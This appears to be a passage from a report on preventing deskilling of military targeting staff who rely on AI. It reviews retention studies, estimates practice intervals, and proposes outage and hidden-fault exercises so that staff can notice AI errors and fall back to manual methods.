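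*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

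The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups contained different patients, and other changes at the clinics may explain part of it. Three months is a very short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point one out. If so, regular work without the software would help more than lessons in what growths look like.

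### Skills that newcomers never learn

Experiments with language models show that people can complete a task without learning it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

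In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise an AI. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it do the work. The test came straight after a short session, so the trial provides little evidence about effects over a career.

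Longer-term evidence is weaker. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored far higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI may explain only some of the gap.

A headquarters should teach newcomers to assess a target by hand before giving them access to the AI. Otherwise the cell will lose the skill as analysts rotate out, even if none of them forget it. If postings last three years, everyone who worked there before the AI arrived will have left within three years of its arrival.

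A military can lose a skill this way without any AI. In an interview summarized by The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism. He said that by 2017, the year Maven began, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. Switching off Maven today would therefore not give a headquarters experienced manual targeters to fall back on, because their numbers were already shrinking when the software arrived.

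The US Navy had to rebuild a skill after a similar gap. In 1998 the Naval Academy announced that it would drop its course in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It resumed instruction in the 2015–16 academic year out of concern that an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. By then, officers who had joined during the gap were approaching command of their own ships. The US Merchant Marine Academy had taught the subject throughout because its graduates needed it to pass their licensing exam. A headquarters could protect manual targeting in the same way, by requiring staff to pass a practical test to hold the post.

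Some manual skills are worth keeping as a check on the AI, even if they are too slow to replace it. Similarly, a position taken from the stars is usually accurate only to a nautical mile or two, which is too imprecise to guide a missile but enough to show that a satellite receiver is 20 miles out.

### Evidence from command posts

The closest evidence on staff work comes from two studies of soldiers learning older command software. In *The Retention of Digital Skills*, Bink, Wampler and Cage (2011) tested soldiers on Command Post of the Future, a program for planning and tracking operations on a shared map. The 30 soldiers who completed the study did 94 per cent of the test items correctly after 24 hours of training, and 83 per cent about five weeks later.

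Nine of the 18 skills declined significantly. The largest fall, from 94 to 74 per cent, was in importing and displaying a product that someone else had shared. Soldiers with more experience of ordinary computers retained their skills better, but those with more military experience did not. Eight soldiers had used the program in the meantime, seven of them only once, and they did no better than the rest. Eight people are too few to show that a single session is useless, but the result is a reason not to count an occasional login as practice.

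In a 2007 U.S. Army Research Institute study, *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*, Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues trained 54 infantry captains for two days on a system for sharing positions and messages. Eight weeks later, the captains' hands-on skill had fallen by 10 per cent, but their scores on a knowledge test had not. A headquarters that checks its readiness with a written quiz could therefore miss the loss. Asking people to rate their own skill may be no better. In a 1973 study that Gawron reviews, neither written quizzes nor pilots' self-assessments predicted how well they flew.

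Both Army studies measured how well people could use software, not how well they worked without it. They are therefore most relevant to the contingency level of the cell's plan, where some analysts go back to older mapping tools, and less relevant to judging from a picture whether a building is still a barracks. No study has followed a military staff through months of AI use and then tested that kind of judgement, so estimates for it come from studies of pilots, doctors and students.

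### Setting a practice interval

*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985), published by the US Army Research Institute, gives a way to estimate how often soldiers need to practise a task. Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it and adds up the points. A table then gives the share of soldiers who could still do the task correctly after a given time without practice. A higher total means slower forgetting. The researchers developed the method from field tests of soldiers, described in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985).

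Suppose an analyst has to prepare one target nomination from a saved database record and an unprocessed picture. The analyst follows a printed eight-step checklist, which includes plotting the position on a paper map, comparing the building in the picture with the record, and measuring the distance to the nearest protected site.

| Question | Answer for this task | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the soldier use a job aid? | Yes, the checklist | 1 |
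| How good is it? | Very good | 25 |
| How many steps are there? | Six to ten | 12 |
| Do the steps have a fixed order? | All of them do | 5 |
| Does the task itself reveal mistakes? | Only at a few steps | 11 |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, but it is fairly easy to meet | 35 |
| How demanding is the thinking? | Complex | 3 |
| How many facts must the soldier memorise? | One to three | 18 |
| How hard are they to remember? | Not hard | 31 |
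| How much manual dexterity does it take? | A little | 0 |
| **Total** | | **141** |

The manual gives prioritising fixed targets as an example of complex thinking, so the low score for that question is appropriate. For a total score of 140, the nearest row in its table, the manual predicts that 36 per cent of soldiers could still do the task after 16 weeks, which would be about seven of the cell's 20 analysts.

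The manual's tables also cover shorter gaps, but a simple approximation shows how to choose an interval. If the same fraction of the remaining capable analysts loses the skill each week, the share still able after *t* weeks is:

*p* = 0.36^(*t*/16)

This gives 73 per cent after five weeks and 68 per cent after six. If the commander wants at least 70 per cent of the analysts ready at any time, the analysts should practise every five weeks. Just before each session, 14 or 15 should still be able to do the task, enough for about 87 nominations a day.

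Judging by the points, the cell could also make the task easier to retain, more by simplifying the judgement than by improving the checklist. Without the checklist, the total falls to 115 or lower. A perfect checklist that left nothing to memorise would raise it only to 149, because a checklist helps with steps more than with judgement. If the cell reduced the judgement to a simple comparison, for example by sending every doubtful building to a senior analyst, the total would rise to 166.

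The method has serious limits for this purpose. It predicts how soldiers will do in a test, and under the manual, users rate the task as the Army tests it, even if it is harder in operations. The same task would score 106 if it had a time limit that analysts struggled to meet. The Army developed the method in the 1980s for individual soldiers' tasks, and it does not indicate which tasks matter most to a mission. DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defence study, found that a training model's results depend greatly on how it represents learning and forgetting.

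The cell should therefore treat five weeks as a first guess and check it. If only 10 of the 20 analysts pass after five weeks, the guess is probably wrong, because 10 or fewer would pass only about 3 per cent of the time if the true pass rate were 73 per cent. On the same approximation, if the pass rate at five weeks is 50 per cent, the analysts would need to practise about every two and a half weeks.

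Practice sessions can be simple. Gawron describes an experiment in which Army trainees learned to operate a missile launch panel on a working copy, an unpowered copy or a reproduction, and all three groups retained the skill equally well. Paper maps and old pictures may be enough for much of the cell's work. Spreading the sessions out also helps, as Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) found in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* when they trained 192 people on a command-and-control simulation and retested them after eight weeks.

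### Exercising an outage and a hidden fault

Individual practice does not show whether the whole plan works. An analyst who knows how to use the saved database may still find that the password has expired. The cell should begin with an announced outage. Exercise controllers switch off the AI at a set time, and the staff work at the contingency level for a full day before moving to paper and voice. The controllers note whether the saved copy opens, whether the printed lists are current and whether the radio operators can reach the patrols named in the plan. Because the outage is announced, the staff can concentrate on doing the work.

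Once the staff can do that, the controllers should test them with an unannounced fault. They run a copy of the system on a closed network, so that false targets cannot reach a real unit, and make a fifth of its nominations wrong. The wrong nominations should arrive on time, look plausible and carry normal confidence scores. A suitable example is a building still listed as a barracks after it has become a school, because an attentive analyst could catch the error from a recent picture.

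Casner and colleagues similarly disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling their pilots, and made one pilot's altimeter give false readings while the other altimeters worked normally. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared the instrument with the others, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The staff exercise therefore has to continue after someone voices a doubt, to see whether staff check the doubt and make a decision based on what they find.

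Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines handled the hidden faults no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The controllers should therefore change the fault in each exercise. One could use outdated records, another a model that misses vehicles in snow, and another an agent with a false note about a bridge.

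Some exercises should contain no fault. Staff who know that every exercise includes one will find it by suspecting everything. If a cell reports a fault in four out of five exercises that have one and in three out of five that don't, the cell is mostly guessing.

The exercise also has to last long enough for the monitoring to work. The control chart described earlier takes about eight days on average to detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent. A two-day exercise would test only whether people notice such a fall unaided. In an exercise that short, the controllers can supply invented test results for the preceding week, with the fault already present, so the staff can read the chart and act on it.

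### What to measure

The exercise needs definitions that two observers would apply the same way. The results below are invented and describe a cell that uses AI to handle 1,000 nominations a day, or about 42 an hour.

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first wrong answer an analyst receives to the first report of a suspected fault | 9 hours |
| Time to switch | From that report to the first nomination made by the fallback | 1 hour |
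| Decisions per hour | Completed nominations after the switch, compared with the 5 an hour in the plan | 3.5 |
| Errors | Wrong nominations approved, and correct ones rejected, before and after the switch | 10 wrong approvals per 100 before, 2 after |

Until it switches to working without the system, the cell approves about four wrong nominations an hour, or 42 in ten hours. Halving the time it takes to notice the failure would prevent about 19 of these, compared with about two from halving the time it takes to switch. The cell should therefore spend its next month on noticing failures sooner, even though the switch is easier to rehearse and to demonstrate to visitors.

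The output of 3.5 nominations an hour is 84 a day, which is what 14 capable analysts would produce. That suggests the other six have lost skill, but a shortage of pictures or a slow computer would have the same effect, so the controllers should also record what people were waiting for. They should count errors as well as output, because accuracy seems to fade sooner than speed. A cell that met its target of 5 an hour by not checking nominations against the picture would be less ready than one that made 3.5 an hour carefully.

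A single exercise gives only one measurement of how long staff take to notice the failure, and that time may depend on who was on duty. The cell should repeat the exercise with different shifts and report the slowest time as well as the average.

### What recent exercises left out

Recent exercises with AI have mostly tested what staff can do when the system is available. The 18th Airborne Corps exercises of 2023 and 2024 measured how few people using Maven could match an older targeting cell. III Armored Corps went four days without a network in 2024, which was a real but accidental test of lost communications, and everyone knew that the network was down.

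The war game in which a team stuck to an AI system's flawed plan came closer to the problem, but nobody had planted that flaw, and the team kept the AI throughout. Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, and this went unnoticed until the lead facilitator pointed it out. This is a good example of an error of omission, but the exercise had no comparison group without AI and no measure of how long the staff would have taken to notice. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners see models fail in training before they use them in operations.

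Michael Hay argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the Army should run proper experiments at its combat training centres, with some units tired or short of time and others not, and vary how the AI presents its answers. He compares working without AI to navigating by map and compass when satellite navigation fails. The comparison fits an outage better than a hidden fault, since soldiers usually notice when their receiver has lost its signal.

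The Pentagon's review of funding for exercises that do not meaningfully include AI need not prevent hidden-fault or outage exercises. A hidden-fault exercise should pass easily because it uses the AI throughout. An outage exercise could also pass by running the AI normally on the first day and switching it off on the second.

### Choosing which skills to keep

Practising a single task by hand takes little staff time, although commanders will object that their staff have none to spare. If each of the 20 analysts prepares one nomination by hand every five weeks, spending two hours on the work and two on feedback, the cell uses 80 of its 8,400 analyst-hours, or about 1 per cent. Ten tasks of that size would take 10 per cent, so the cell has to choose which tasks to practise.

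The skills most worth practising are those that the staff would need within the first hour, that they would forget quickly and that nobody could relearn in time. CNA's *Measuring Learning Transfer*, a study for the US Navy, used panels of experts to identify which trained skills were most likely to decay. A headquarters could ask its own experienced analysts to do the same, then use the Army's questionnaire where they disagree. This is one possible ranking for the cell:

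| Skill | When the cell needs it | Who should keep it | How to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a record against a recent picture | At once, and to catch faults | All analysts | As part of daily work |
| Ordering the switch and dividing the work | At once | Watch officers and their deputies | In every exercise |
| Preparing a full nomination by hand | Within hours | All analysts | Every five weeks at first |
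| Using the older mapping software | Within hours | Six analysts, spread across shifts | Monthly at first |
| Writing long assessments | After several days | A few experienced analysts | Relearn when needed |
| Making briefing slides by hand | Perhaps never | Nobody | Drop it |

Practising the top-ranked skill need not take any extra time. The cell already re-checks about 25 listed buildings a day, so each of its 20 analysts can re-check at least one without AI. Real work may also be better practice than drills. Gawron cites a 1967 study of military pilots in which those who flew only to stay proficient had more weaknesses than those who flew as part of their job. The weaknesses were greater after two years of flying only to stay proficient.

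Relying on a few specialists saves training time, but the fallback then depends on where they are. If the six users of the older software all work the day shift, the cell has no contingency level at night. Personnel offices also need to know who the specialists are, so that the cell does not lose three of them in one summer's postings.

It can be reasonable to give up a manual skill, especially if another automatic system can do the work without sharing the AI's data or model. But the planner should then remove the manual method from the PACE plan and reassess how much the command depends on the AI. If the method stays in the plan, it becomes one of Shelby's fictional fallbacks, and a commander may accept risks in the belief that staff can still use it.
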